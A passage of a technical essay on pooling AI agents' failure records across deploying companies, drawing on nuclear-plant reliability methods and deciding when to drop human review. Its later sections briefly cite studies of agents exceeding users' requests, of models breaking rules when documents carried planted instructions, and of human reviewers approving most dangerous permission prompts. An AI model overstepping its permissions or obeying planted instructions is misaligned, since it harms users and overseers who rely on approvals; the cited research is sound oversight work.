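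Estimates of κ can be very imprecise. If the true value is 200 and the operator has 20 companies with 200 runs each, the observed variance could easily be anywhere from slightly under half to about 1.75 times its expected value. At the upper end of that range, the estimate of κ is about 80. At the lower end, the companies differ less than they would by chance alone, and the estimate is infinite. B's estimated failure rate would be 4.9% with the first estimate of κ and exactly 2.0% with the second, which is the group average, despite its 12 failures.

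The infinite case occurs in practice. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on identifying improvements when agents evolve, estimated a Beta prior by the method of moments across many candidates. On tasks where the candidates performed alike, the estimated prior collapsed to a single point, so every candidate got the same score. Limiting κ to 100 prevented this, and higher limits led to the same main conclusion. A pool operator should also set a limit to prevent accidental complete pooling. Any limit is a judgement about how similar deployers can be, and the operator should publish it.

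### Failures per hour, and a test at nuclear plants

Some agents work continuously, such as one that monitors a company's servers all night, so their exposure is better measured in hours than in runs. Statisticians use the gamma-Poisson model for this. The true number of failures per hour varies across deployers according to a Gamma distribution, which covers all positive numbers and here has an average of *a*/*b*. The number of failures *x* in *T* hours follows the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of events that occur independently at a steady rate. The posterior is Gamma(*a* + *x*, *b* + *T*), and the weight on a deployer's own data is *T*/(*T* + *b*), so *b* corresponds to κ but is measured in hours. With a prior of Gamma(4, 2000), the pool mean is 2 failures per 1,000 hours. A deployer with no failures in 500 hours gets an estimate of 4/2,500, or 1.6 per 1,000 hours, and its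 own record has a weight of 20%, the same as company A's.

Nuclear engineers took up these methods in the early 1980s because important parts in a power plant fail so rarely that one plant may have no failures for years. Martz and Bryson (1983) developed a procedure for combining up to five sources of data in plant risk assessments. A year later, Hill and colleagues adapted Stein's approach to a national database of plant equipment. They derived a gamma-Poisson version because Stein's own formula did not suit failure counts from parts that had been observed for very different lengths of time.

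They applied it to leaks in eight types of globe valve. Manually operated valves had 31 leaks in 237 million hours, and their estimated rate barely changed, from 0.131 to 0.134 leaks per million hours. Hydraulic valves had 7 leaks in 1.7 million hours, and their rate fell from 4.1 to 3.3. Eight types are a small sample for estimating how much valve types differ, so they shrank each rate only 5/7 as much as the basic formula would. For *k* groups, their correction multiplies the usual shrinkage by (*k* − 3)/(*k* − 1), which leaves a third of it with four groups and none with three.

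Explosively operated valves had no leaks in 0.55 million hours, and the method gave them a rate of 0.56 leaks per million hours, even though their design makes leaks impossible. Similarly, if D's agent has no permission to issue refunds, the operator shouldn't give it the pool's rate for wrong refunds, however few runs D has.

Hill and colleagues then simulated data resembling the valve records, drawing ten sets of true rates and generating 500 sets of failure counts from each. The total squared error of the separate estimates was 34% higher than that of the shrunken ones, although the separate estimates did better in two of the ten sets. In another simulation, shrinkage improved the estimate most for the valve type with the fewest hours and made it slightly worse for the type with the most hours. These results favour shrinkage partly because the simulated rates came from a Gamma distribution,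 as the method requires.

Gribok, Agarwal and Yadav (2018), in *Performance of Empirical Bayes Estimation Techniques Used in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, tested empirical Bayes methods on real records. They estimated failure rates for five kinds of equipment at US plants from 1998 to 2000 data, then compared the estimates with each plant's record over the next 15 years. The best methods sometimes had only about half the typical error of each plant's own rate. One of them was a form of Stein's estimator, and another estimated the shape of the prior from the data without requiring a Gamma curve. Methods that did fit a Gamma curve had errors in the same range as the plants' own rates.

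The industry average, which ignores differences between plants, also did well, even though a statistical test had shown that the plants' rates differed. With three years of data on rare failures, the random error in a plant's own rate can be larger than the real difference between that plant and the rest. A new pool of agents may be in the same position at first, so its operator should compare partial pooling with a plain average on later records before trusting the more elaborate method. Priors chosen to contain as little information as possible did worst. For one type of pump, even the best method gave worse estimates than the plant's own record at 33 of 99 plants, although it lowered the total error.

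### One best prior, or many plausible ones

The estimates so far use empirical Bayes, in which the operator estimates the prior from the pooled records, then treats it as known when calculating each deployer's posterior. A full hierarchical model also puts a distribution, called a hyperprior, on μ and κ. It averages each deployer's estimate over the possible pairs of μ and κ, weighting each pair by how plausible it is given the data.

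If the records make κ = 80, κ = 200 and κ = 1,000 equally plausible, and the pool mean is fixed at 2%, company B's estimated failure rate is 4.9%, 4.0% or 2.7%, respectively. With empirical Bayes, the operator might report 4.0% and an interval that ignores the other two values of κ. The full model averages the three estimates, giving about 3.8%, and its interval is wider because it includes the uncertainty about κ. The difference is small in a pool with hundreds of deployers, but with only a few, empirical Bayes makes the estimates look more certain than they are.

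Empirical Bayes also uses each deployer's data twice, once to estimate the prior and again to update it. This matters in a pool of five companies but hardly at all in a pool of 200. Analysts for ZEDB, Germany's nuclear reliability database, avoid the double use by estimating each plant's prior from the other plants' records and then updating it with the plant's own (Becker, Camarinopoulos and colleagues, 2016, *ZEDB Data Base*).

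Nuclear analysts call the full version a two-stage Bayesian model. Becker and colleagues compare it with complete pooling for one type of generator transformer failure, which had occurred nine times in 4.8 million hours at 15 plants. Both approaches gave an average of about two failures per million hours. Under complete pooling, the rate had a 90% probability of being between 1.1 and 3.1 per million hours, but two of the 15 plants fell outside that range, when at most one should have. The two-stage range was 0.3 to 5.7. A plant with no records of its own needs this wider range because its rate may differ from the average, and the narrower range only reflects uncertainty about the average itself. The same applies to company D.

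By 2003 the method was established enough for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to include it in a handbook, NUREG/CR-6823, by Atwood, LaChance, Martz and colleagues. The handbook covers empirical Bayes and the full hierarchical model, with worked examples from plant data. For empirical Bayes, it includes a correction that widens the intervals to account for uncertainty in the estimated prior.

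Having few deployers remains a problem even with a full model. Bunea, Charitos and colleagues (2003), in *Two-stage Bayesian models*, show that the choice of hyperprior still affects the results when there are only about ten plants, however long analysts observe them. With unlimited time, analysts would know the ten failure rates exactly, but ten rates are a small sample of how plants vary. More runs from the same ten travel companies would likewise not settle the value of κ, which requires data from more companies.

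Bunea and colleagues tried four reasonable hyperpriors on the same records. With 12 plants, the 95% upper limits on one plant's failure rate were within 20% of each other. With three plants that had one failure among them, the highest limit was three times the lowest. They also compared their own implementation of a gamma model with ZEDB's on those three plants, and the lower limits differed by more than a factor of three. The two teams had cut off the range of possible *a* and *b* values at different points, and the data could not show which was right. A simpler empirical Bayes method, proposed by the engineer Jussi Vaurio in 1987, cannot produce an answer with only two plants or when no plant has had a failure.

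Kelly and Atwood (2008), in *Bayesian Modeling of Population Variability*, warn that when plants vary a lot, the population average can depend heavily on which family of curves the analyst chooses for the prior. Most full models also require simulating thousands of plausible combinations of the unknown rates, and Agarwal and Yadav (2017), in *Nonparametric Empirical Bayes Estimation Through Deconvolution*, note that the simulation may take a long time to reach a stable answer.

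A pool of AI deployers will probably start with few members, so it should begin with a full Bayesian model and report each deployer's estimate under several hyperpriors. If the upper limit on company A's failure rate ranges from 2% to 6% depending on the hyperprior, A's managers should see the whole range. Empirical Bayes is a good choice later, when there are enough deployers for the two methods to agree, because anyone can check its arithmetic by hand.

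### Adding what the operator knows about each deployer

The beta-binomial model treats all deployers as interchangeable before it takes their records into account. D starts at 2% whether it changes simple return flights or trips with six stops. The logit-normal model can include such differences. It describes failure rates on the log-odds scale, where the log-odds of *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). This scale has no upper or lower limit, so adding or subtracting an effect can never push a failure rate below 0% or above 100%. For deployer *i*,

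log-odds(*pᵢ*) = *m* + *c* × *zᵢ* + *uᵢ*

Here *m* is the baseline, *zᵢ* is an explanatory variable such as the share of trips with several stops, and *c* is its effect. The last term, *uᵢ*, covers the differences that the variable does not explain. It follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation τ, the between-context spread. The number of failures still follows the binomial distribution.

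Without any explanatory variables, a τ of about 0.54 gives roughly the same spread as Beta(4, 196), with about two thirds of the companies having true failure rates between 1% and 3%. Adding a variable that explains some of the differences between companies makes τ smaller, so each company's estimate can draw more on the others' data.

Suppose the records show that the odds of failure are twice as high for trips with several stops, which means *c* is about 0.69. If a typical company that handles only simple trips has a failure rate of 2%, and D handles only trips with several stops, D's estimate would start at about 3.9%. Each company's estimate then shrinks toward the rate the model predicts for companies like it. Hill and colleagues recommended a similar method as the next step for nuclear data. The model could account for a deployer's human checks, permissions or type of customer in the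 same way, if the shared records include them.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) used a similar approach in a trial that compared people who had help from a language model with people who had only the internet. The researchers fitted some models that treated the five tasks separately and others that partially pooled them, with the type of help as an explanatory variable. Among the models that also allowed for each participant's skill, they chose a partially pooled one because it best predicted results left out of the fit. A pool operator could test an explanatory variable in the same way, by checking whether it improves predictions for deployers left out of the fit.

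A model with explanatory variables must also specify whether the prior is equally strong for every deployer. *HSPR* (2026), which estimates a coding agent's benchmark score from some of the tasks, sets the strength of the prior to κ/(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the rate expected for a group of tasks. The prior is therefore about 13 times as strong at an expected rate of 2% as at 50%. That might suit a pool in which low failure rates are also stable, but it would make a deployer's first few failures count for less where managers expect almost none. The logit-normal model uses the same τ at every rate, though its spread in percentage points also narrows near zero.

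The logit-normal model has no simple formula for the posterior, so the operator needs software such as Stan, and deployers can't easily check the results by hand. With few deployers, a variable can also easily appear to explain their differences by chance. If the only two companies that allow group bookings are also the only two with old reservation systems, the operator can't determine with any model which of the two causes the failures. The operator should choose a few variables before seeing the failure counts, starting with the mix of tasks.

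## Checking whether contexts and versions are alike enough

Company D starts with an estimated failure rate of 2% before its agent has changed any bookings. That estimate is useful only if D resembles the companies whose records produced it and those companies used the same version of the agent that D will use. Adding more runs to the pool cannot establish either condition. The pool operator has to compare the deployers' work, measure how much their failure rates differ, and check each new record against what the pool predicted.

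### Exchangeable deployers

Deployers are exchangeable if, before seeing the failure records, the operator has no reason to expect a higher failure rate at one than at another. The operator could swap the deployers' names without changing any forecast. Exchangeable deployers can still have very different failure rates, because exchangeability concerns only what the operator knows in advance. Partial pooling assumes exchangeability when it starts every deployer from the same Beta curve.

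Exchangeability fails when the operator knows something about a company that is relevant to its failures, for example that D handles mostly trips with many stops. If companies joined the pool because the agent already worked well for them, their average will be too optimistic for a company still deciding whether to use it.

Deployers' contexts can also differ in how much experience each deployer has with an agent. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined performance fixes that coding agents proposed to software projects. Projects that had never dealt with the agent accepted 37% of its fixes, while those that had already accepted 20 or more of its changes accepted 70%. Acceptance varied more with this history than with any measured property of the fix. Experienced projects may trust the agent more, or they may have learned which work suits it. Either way, their acceptance rate is a poor predictor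 of the rate at a project new to the agent.

Pooling models also assume two kinds of independence, which *A non-parametric two-stage Bayesian model using Dirichlet distribution* (Bunea, Cooke and colleagues, 2003) states for nuclear plants. The first is that once analysts know how failure rates vary across the whole population, one plant's record gives them no further information about another's rate. Two travel companies with the same owner and procedures would violate this, because they probably resemble each other more than they resemble the rest. The second is that, given its failure rate, a plant's failures don't depend on events elsewhere. An outage in a shared airline system would violate this by making several agents fail at once.

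Few real pools meet these conditions exactly, but an operator can often get closer by adjusting for known differences between companies before comparing them. The mix of tasks is the obvious difference to adjust for first.

### Adjusting for the mix of tasks

Suppose the agent fails on 1% of easy bookings and 10% of hard ones at every company. At a company where 10% of bookings are hard, it will fail on 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9% of its runs. At one where 70% are hard, it will fail on 0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 10% = 7.3%. The second company's failure rate is almost four times as high, even though the agent is equally reliable at both on bookings of the same difficulty.

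If the pool records failures separately for each task type, the operator can reweight them to match a new deployer's work:

expected rate = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*p*ₖ

Here *p*₁ is the pool's failure rate on the first task type and *w*₁ is that type's share of the new deployer's runs. The same calculation helps compare existing members. A company with 70% hard bookings and a 5% failure rate fails less often than expected from the pool's rates, while a company with 10% hard bookings and a 3% failure rate fails more often than expected.

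Reweighting can waste much of a pool. If only 1,000 of its 10,000 runs were hard bookings, the estimate for a company with 70% hard bookings depends mostly on those 1,000. Its 95% interval would run from about 6.0% to 8.6%, as wide as the interval from a pool of about 1,500 runs with the right mix. If no member has handled group bookings, reweighting gives no estimate for them, so the new deployer has to test those itself.

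The formula also assumes that a hard booking is equally hard everywhere. If D's hard bookings fail 15% of the time instead of 10%, its actual failure rate will be 10.8%, not the reweighted estimate of 7.3%. Finer categories would help, but each would contain fewer runs.

Evidence from software development suggests that adjusting for measured differences leaves much of the variation between projects unexplained. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, studied changes that five coding agents proposed to public software projects in the first seven months of 2025. Projects varied greatly in how long they took to accept or reject a change. Russo adjusted for the size, type and date of each change, whether anyone had commented on it, which agent had made it, and each project's popularity, programming language and activity. These adjustments removed 41% of the variance between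 projects. Adding the project's age and the size of its code removed less than 1% of the rest.

Removing 41% of the variance reduces the standard deviation by only 23%, so even a good set of explanatory variables may leave contexts quite different. This evidence concerns waiting times rather than failure rates, and a pool may have better information about its members than Russo could get from public records. An operator that has adjusted for task mix should still measure the remaining spread rather than assume it is small.

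### Many runs from few companies

An agent may fail at a task on one attempt and succeed on the next. On *CoworkerBench* (2026), a test of everyday office work, the best agent attempted 94 tasks three times each and solved 84.0% at least once but only 50.0% all three times. Averaging over more attempts reduces this execution noise but not the differences between tasks.

Milletarì and Kundu separate the two. If an evaluator attempts each of *M* tasks *N* times, the variance of the average success rate is

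variance between tasks / *M* + average variance within a task / (*M* × *N*)

Repeating the same tasks reduces only the second term. In a simulation with 20 tasks of widely varying difficulty and 20 attempts at each, the correct standard error of the average was 0.073. Treating all 400 attempts as independent gave 0.025, about a third of that. With more attempts at the same 20 tasks, the incorrect figure kept shrinking.

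The same thing happens with deployers in place of tasks. Runs at one company share that company's true failure rate, so they resemble each other more than runs from different companies do. In the beta-binomial model, the correlation between two runs at the same company is 1/(κ + 1), where κ is the strength of the pool's prior in runs. If each company contributes *n* runs and the pool has *N* runs in total, they are worth

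*N* / (1 + (*n* − 1)/(κ + 1))

independent runs for estimating the average. With κ = 200, the value of 10,000 runs depends heavily on how many companies they come from.

| Companies | Runs from each | Worth in independent runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10,000 | 197 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,675 |
| 100 | 100 | 6,700 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 9,571 |

Ten companies could provide at most the equivalent of 2,010 independent runs, however long they recorded. If the average failure rate were 2%, an analyst who treated their 10,000 runs as independent would report a 95% interval of about 1.7% to 2.3%, but the correct interval is about 1.3% to 2.7%. A pool operator should therefore publish the number of companies next to the number of runs, and generally prefer a small record from a new member to a larger one from an existing member.

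### The average and the next company

Even with a perfect estimate of the average, D would not know its own failure rate. D needs a prediction interval, the range in which a new company's rate will probably fall. The interval's width depends on τ, the between-context spread on the log-odds scale.

A pool average of 2% has log-odds of −3.89. To get a 95% prediction interval, the operator adds and subtracts 1.96τ and converts the results back to percentages. If τ is 0.3, a newcomer's rate should be between about 1.1% and 3.5%. If τ is 1.2, the range is from about 0.2% to 18%. The 2% average is a useful forecast only in the pool where τ is 0.3.

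Adding companies to the pool makes the average more precise but doesn't narrow the prediction interval much. Suppose a pool has 20 companies, each with enough runs that chance hardly affects its record, and τ is 1.2. The standard error of the average on the log-odds scale is 1.2/√20, or about 0.27, so the 95% interval for the centre of the pool is about 1.2% to 3.3%. With 2,000 companies, both ends of that interval would be very close to 2%. A new company's rate could still be anywhere from 0.2% to 18%, because the companies differ that much. Only runs of its own, or information about how it differs from the others, can narrow that range.

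*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) has the clearest field data on one agent at many companies. From May to September 2026, 100 companies' websites randomly assigned visitors to a sales agent called Javo, a rival agent, no agent or, at some sites, human staff. On the 85 sites that took orders or bookings directly, Javo raised revenue per visitor by an average of 10.0%, with a 95% interval of 5.1% to 14.9%. The true effect varied between sites with a standard deviation of 3.0 percentage points. Combining this with the average's standard error of about 2.5 points gives an uncertainty for a new site of √(3.0² + 2.5²), or about 3.9 points, and a prediction interval of 2.3% to 17.7%.

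Those results are encouraging for pooling, because the agent would probably help at a new site too. But Tannenbaum runs the company that sells Javo, and many of the sites came from his clients and contacts, so other sites may differ more. Revenue is also much easier to compare than serious failures. Auditors read a random sample of 2,000 of Javo's conversations, about 20 per site, and found no unauthorised offers. But 20 conversations without such an offer are too few to rule out a rate of 14% at a particular site. The trial therefore provides almost no evidence about how the rate of serious failures varies between companies, even though it had millions of visitors.

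### How far results carry over

Russo gives a rough value for τ for coding agents. After adjustment, differences between projects accounted for 26% of the variation in whether projects rejected an agent's change. On the log-odds scale, the variance within a project is fixed at π²/3, or about 3.29. The variance between projects is therefore 3.29 × 0.26/0.74, and its square root, τ, is about 1.1. If the travel companies' failure rates varied this much around 2%, a newcomer's rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 15%.

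Rejection is only a loose guide to how often agents fail, because a project can reject good work or accept bad work. Across the same projects, the variance between projects in rejection was also about 2.4 times as large for agents' changes as for people's. A company's long experience with human staff may therefore be a poor guide to how it will fare with an agent.

Benchmark results show how much the task itself matters. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 30,859 attempts at tasks from 22 benchmarks. Its main statistical model covered 29,923 of these attempts, on nine benchmarks, with 54 AI models and 13 scaffolds, and split the variation in success into separate sources on the log-odds scale.

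| Source of variation | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- |
| Differences between benchmarks | 2.45 |
| Differences between tasks on one benchmark | 2.41 |
| Scaffolds doing better or worse on particular tasks | 1.03 |
| AI models doing better or worse on particular tasks | 0.88 |
| Overall differences between scaffolds | 0.79 |
| Overall differences between AI models | 0.78 |
| AI models doing better or worse on particular benchmarks | 0.52 |

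Moving to a benchmark one standard deviation easier multiplies the odds of success by nearly 12, compared with about 2.2 for moving to an AI model one standard deviation better. The benchmarks range from web searches to competitive programming, so companies that all use an agent to change bookings should differ far less. If deployers did differ as much as the benchmarks, a pool averaging 2% would be useless, because a newcomer's rate could be anywhere from 0.02% to 71%. The benchmark standard deviation, 2.45 in log-odds, is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 1.39 to 4.21, because it rests on only nine benchmarks.

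Comparisons between AI models carry over better than success rates do. Hardy and colleagues measured the reliability of a ranking from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the differences in the models' scores would persist on new tasks and with new scaffolds. The projected reliability was about 0.44 when all the tasks came from one benchmark and 0.75 when the same number of tasks was spread over nine. But they found too little signal in these benchmarks for reliable absolute scores. With a pool of agents, a new deployer may likewise be able to learn which of two AI models is better before it can estimate how often either will fail. That helps a company choose an agent, but the retailer needs to know whether wrong refunds are below one in a thousand.

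Even rankings can reverse when the kind of work changes. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) tested whether AI models broke rules while doing office work. The models that never broke rules on refunds or patient-record tickets often broke them when handling confidential fields or documents containing planted instructions. Claude Opus 5.5 showed the reverse pattern. A retailer shouldn't treat an agent's good record on refunds as evidence that it can safely handle personnel files.

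The types of failure also vary. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026) asked agents to speed up several software systems. Incorrect results made up 44.2% of the failures on one system and 3.1% on another, and the system generally mattered more than the agent configuration. Two companies with the same overall failure rate may therefore have very different shares of serious failures, so the operator should estimate the spread separately for each severity.

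All of these comparisons need some overlap between agents and contexts. In Russo's main sample, 285 of 392 projects received changes from only one of the five agents. If every travel company used a different configuration, the operator could not tell whether B had a worse agent or harder bookings. A few companies running two configurations side by side would make the pool much more informative.

### Why pooling makes some estimates worse

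Pooling can make an individual member's estimate less accurate. When Gribok and colleagues checked estimates against later records, they found that pooling had worsened the pump estimates at 33 of 99 plants. For the other kinds of equipment, the share ranged from 3 of 22 plants for chillers to 12 of 29 for motor-driven compressors. Across all five kinds, pooling worsened 75 of 218 estimates, about a third.

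We should expect a figure like this even when pooling works as intended. Suppose the true rates and the errors both follow normal distributions, and the formula gives equal weight to a company's own record and the pool mean. Shrinkage then halves the average squared error but makes about 35% of the individual estimates worse. It does harm when a record happens to be accurate already or already errs towards the pool mean. In the nuclear data, the later records also contain some random error, so a few of the 75 may not really have been worse.

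The size of the errors matters more than their number. Gribok and colleagues warn that the harm can be severe for plants with unusually high failure rates, and that nobody can know in advance which estimates will be worse. Suppose a travel company's true failure rate is 10%, and the operator uses the same prior as for companies A to D, with a mean of 2% and κ = 200. The company's estimate will average only 3.6% after 50 runs and 6.0% after 200. The underestimate is therefore largest for the company that risks the most by giving its agent more freedom.

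This is a reason not to judge a pool only by its total error, which can fall while a few members get dangerously low estimates. The operator should also leave out each company in turn, predict its record from the others' records, and count how often the prediction interval contains the actual result. If 95% intervals contain only 80% of the results, the model understates how much companies differ.

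Leaving out members one at a time also shows whether the pool depends too heavily on one of them. When Hardy and colleagues did this with benchmarks, the reliability of the rankings fell most when they removed CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing scientific results. Removing any one AI model hardly changed how much of the variation came from each source. Like CORE-Bench Hard, one large and unusual company in a pool of deployers could strongly influence everyone else's estimates.

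### Checking a record against the pool

Pearson's chi-squared test checks whether all the companies could have the same failure rate. For each company, the operator squares the difference between the actual and expected number of failures, divides by the variance that chance alone would produce, and then adds up the results. If the companies have the same failure rate, the total should be close to the number of companies minus one.

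This test often misses real differences in a new pool, when each company has contributed few runs. Suppose there are 20 companies, κ is 200 and the average failure rate is 2%. With 50 runs from each company, the total would average about 24, below the usual threshold of 30 for declaring a difference, so passing the test at that point would not show that the companies are alike. With 200 runs from each, the total would average about 38.

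A prior-data conflict check looks at one company at a time. It compares the company's record with the records that the pool's prior would lead us to expect. Under the prior for the travel companies, B should have about 4 failures in 200 runs, but it had 12. The variance of the expected count is

*n*μ(1 − μ)(κ + *n*)/(κ + 1)

where μ is the pool mean. For B this is about 7.8, so the standard deviation is 2.8 and B's record is about 2.9 standard deviations above expectation. The operator should estimate the prior without B's data, since B's failures would otherwise raise both the mean and the spread and make its record look less unusual.

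Under the beta-binomial model, about one company in 60 would have 12 or more failures. A normal distribution would give about one in 500, but failure counts are skewed. B's record deserves attention in a pool of ten companies, but a pool of several hundred should contain a few like it by chance.

If there is a conflict, the operator should first recheck the record. B may handle harder trips, count late changes as failures or audit its agent more thoroughly than the others do. If so, the operator can correct the data or add an explanatory variable. If the operator finds no explanation, B may simply have a higher failure rate, and the estimate should depend less on the pool.

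A mixture prior makes that adjustment automatically. It combines the pool's curve with a much wider one, in case a company is unlike the rest. The operator might start with 90% of the weight on Beta(4, 196) and 10% on Beta(1, 9), which averages 10% but counts as only ten runs. After seeing a company's record, the operator multiplies each curve's weight by the probability of that record under that curve, then rescales the weights so they add up to one.

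For B, the probability of 12 failures in 200 runs was 0.67% under the pool's curve and 2.65% under the wide curve. Multiplying these by the starting weights of 90% and 10% gives 0.60% and 0.27%. The wide curve accounts for about 31% of the total, so its weight rises from 10% to about 31%. The table compares B with A and with a new company, E, whose agent has failed in 30 of 200 runs.

| Company | Own record | Estimate from the pool's curve | Final weight on the wide curve | Estimate from the mixture |
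| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 in 50 | 1.6% | 4% | 1.6% |
| B | 12 in 200 | 4.0% | 31% | 4.7% |
| E | 30 in 200 | 8.5% | Over 99% | 14.8% |

The mixture leaves A's estimate alone, raises B's a little and almost stops using the pool for E. These results depend on which wide curve the operator chooses. With a flat one, the wide curve's weight for B would have fallen from 10% to about 8%. A flat curve spreads its probability over failure rates as high as 90%, so it predicts B's record slightly less well than the pool's curve. The operator should therefore choose a wide curve that covers bad but believable failure rates, and publish the choice before new records arrive.

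Bunea and colleagues allow for unusual plants in another way. They divide the possible failure rates into four ranges and use the data to estimate how likely a plant is to fall in each. In one example, four plants had between 5 and 25 failures per 1,000 hours, and a fifth had none. After the fifth plant had run for 100 hours, including the other plants' data raised its estimated rate from 4.1 to 4.8 failures per 1,000 hours. After 10,000 hours, the estimate was 0.12 with or without the other plants' data. The method can be solved exactly, but its results depend somewhat on how many ranges are used and where they begin and end.

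### Old versions of the agent

The same problem arises within a single company when a developer updates an agent. The old version's runs are relevant to the new one, but they come from a different agent configuration. Deleting them would make every deployer gather evidence from scratch after each update, and counting them in full could hide a new fault for months.

One compromise is to count each old run as a fraction of a new one, an approach statisticians call a power prior. Suppose the old version failed in 40 of 4,000 runs, and the new version has failed in 6 of its first 100. Counting all runs equally gives 46 failures in 4,100 runs, or 1.1%. Giving each old run a weight of 0.1 turns the old record into 4 failures in 400 runs, and the combined rate is 10 in 500, or 2.0%.

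The right weight depends on how much updates usually change the failure rate. If the rate is *p* and a typical update moves it up or down by *d*, then *n* old runs should each have a weight of about

1 / (1 + *nd*²/(*p*(1 − *p*)))

A weight of 0.1 is right for 4,000 old runs with a 1% failure rate if updates typically change that rate by about half a percentage point. For the same typical change, 400 old runs should get a weight of about 0.5. The larger record needs a lower weight because it would otherwise make the estimate for the new version look more precise than it is. A pool can estimate the typical change, *d*, from earlier updates, or its members can replay a fixed set of past requests on both versions in a test environment.

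An update's average effect can be misleading for a particular deployer. Milletarì and Kundu compared an AI model before and after further training, on about 100 simulated tasks in each of five lines of business. The model's success rate rose by 14.5 percentage points in banking support but by only 3.9 in retail. Even in banking support, the observed success rate fell on 28 of 104 tasks, although some of those falls were probably due to chance. The deployer should therefore estimate an update's effect separately for each task type where it has enough runs.

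Changes to the surrounding software need the same treatment, even if the AI model stays the same. Hardy and colleagues found that a different scaffold can change which tasks an agent solves without improving its overall score. After such a change, a deployer might see the same failure rate even though the failures are now lost bookings instead of minor itinerary errors.

A deployer that discounts old runs should also check whether they conflict with the new ones. If the new version still failed 1% of the time, the chance of 6 or more failures in 100 runs would be about one in 1,900. The version has therefore almost certainly got worse or the work has changed, and even the discounted estimate of 2.0% is too low. Reducing the old runs' weight to 0.01 raises the estimate to 4.6%, and dropping them raises it to 6%. The deployer should use 6% until it has found the cause.

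## Deciding how much autonomy to grant

To decide whether an employee should keep approving an agent's work, a company needs the agent's estimated failure rate, the cost of the approval and the losses it prevents. Suppose each of the travel companies pays $2 to have an employee check and approve a booking change, the employee catches every failure, and a failure that reaches a customer costs $60. If the agent fails with probability *p*, dropping the approval saves $2 per run but adds 60*p* dollars in expected losses. Letting the agent act without approval therefore saves money when *p* is below 2/60, or about 3.3%.

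The table applies this threshold to companies A to D, using their estimates from partial pooling.

| Company | Own record | Average estimate | 95th percentile | Chance that the true rate exceeds 3.3% | Average gain per run from dropping review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 in 50 | 1.6% | 3.08% | 3% | $1.04 |
| B | 12 in 200 | 4.0% | 5.73% | 74% | −$0.40 |
| C | 5 in 5,000 | 0.17% | 0.28% | Almost zero | $1.90 |
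| D | No runs | 2.0% | 3.85% | 10% | $0.80 |

The pooled evidence lets A drop review, which its own 50 clean runs could not justify because they leave an upper limit of nearly 6% on its failure rate. The margin is thin. If a failure cost $70 instead of $60, the threshold would fall to 2.9%, below A's 95th percentile. C could have dropped review on its own record, and B should keep reviewing. D's average is below the threshold but its 95th percentile is above it, so D has to choose which measure to use.

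### When the average is enough

If every failure costs the same and D can absorb the losses, D should base its decision on the average failure rate. Its expected loss per run is $60 times that average, however wide the range of plausible rates, and the average already includes the 10% chance of a rate above 3.3%. Even if the true rate were at the 95th percentile, D would lose only 31 cents more per run than if it reviewed everything, and it could bring the reviewer back once it noticed.

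The 95th percentile matters more when a high failure rate costs more than the sum of the individual failures. Suppose an airline will stop working with D if D mishandles more than 3.3% of its bookings over a year. D would still save 80 cents per run on average, but it would have roughly a one in ten chance of losing the contract. D should be equally cautious if it would have to dismiss reviewers it couldn't easily rehire, or if customers would bear losses that the $60 leaves out. D also needs a way to detect failures after review stops, such as random audits, or it could lose money for months without noticing.

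### Reviewers who miss failures

If a reviewer catches only a share *s* of failures, review prevents less and the threshold rises:

autonomy pays when *p* < cost of review / (*s* × cost of a failure)

A reviewer who catches 80% of failures raises the threshold from 3.3% to 4.2%. Real reviewers may catch far fewer. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who approved each action separately let through 40.3% of the actions that overreached. If the travel companies' reviewers missed the same share of failures, the threshold would be 5.6%.

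Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a larger test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the research firm running the test replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

With a catch rate of 13.6%, the threshold rises to 24.5%, so an agent that ruins one booking in five could work alone. At that failure rate, losses average $12.00 per run without review, while the review and the remaining losses together come to $12.37, so the review isn't worth its $2. But the formula covers only those two options. If an employee could make the change for $8, the company shouldn't use the agent for this work.

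An automated check may be better than the human reviewer. In Anthropic's test, the check built into Claude Code blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. Adding a person would have helped little, since the testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the check missed. If such a check cost five cents per run and worked as well on bookings, it would be worth keeping for any agent that fails more than about once in 1,070 runs. D could then drop its human reviewer and still block most failures.

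That result comes from a company testing its own product on obviously dangerous commands, which are easier to spot than a slightly wrong fare. In Yan's study, automated review let through about 46% of the excessive actions, slightly more than the people did. Yan also had users set rules in advance for types of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved most of the excessive actions when asked. A company that wants a firm limit has to choose "never" for some actions.

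### How much autonomy companies and users grant now

Surveys from the second half of 2026 differ widely on how much organizations let agents act. PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI's Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) reported in July that every wholesale firm, 90% of retailers and 85% of construction firms in its survey let agents look things up but not act. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* covers a survey of 1,754 business and government leaders, published in December, in which 41% said their organizations let agents make or approve material business decisions, but only 6% could monitor most or all of their agents, detect problems and recover from them. Pogorelec's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) reports that over half of 3,600 decision-makers surveyed said their AI can act on its own. The samples and questions differ too much to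 show a trend.

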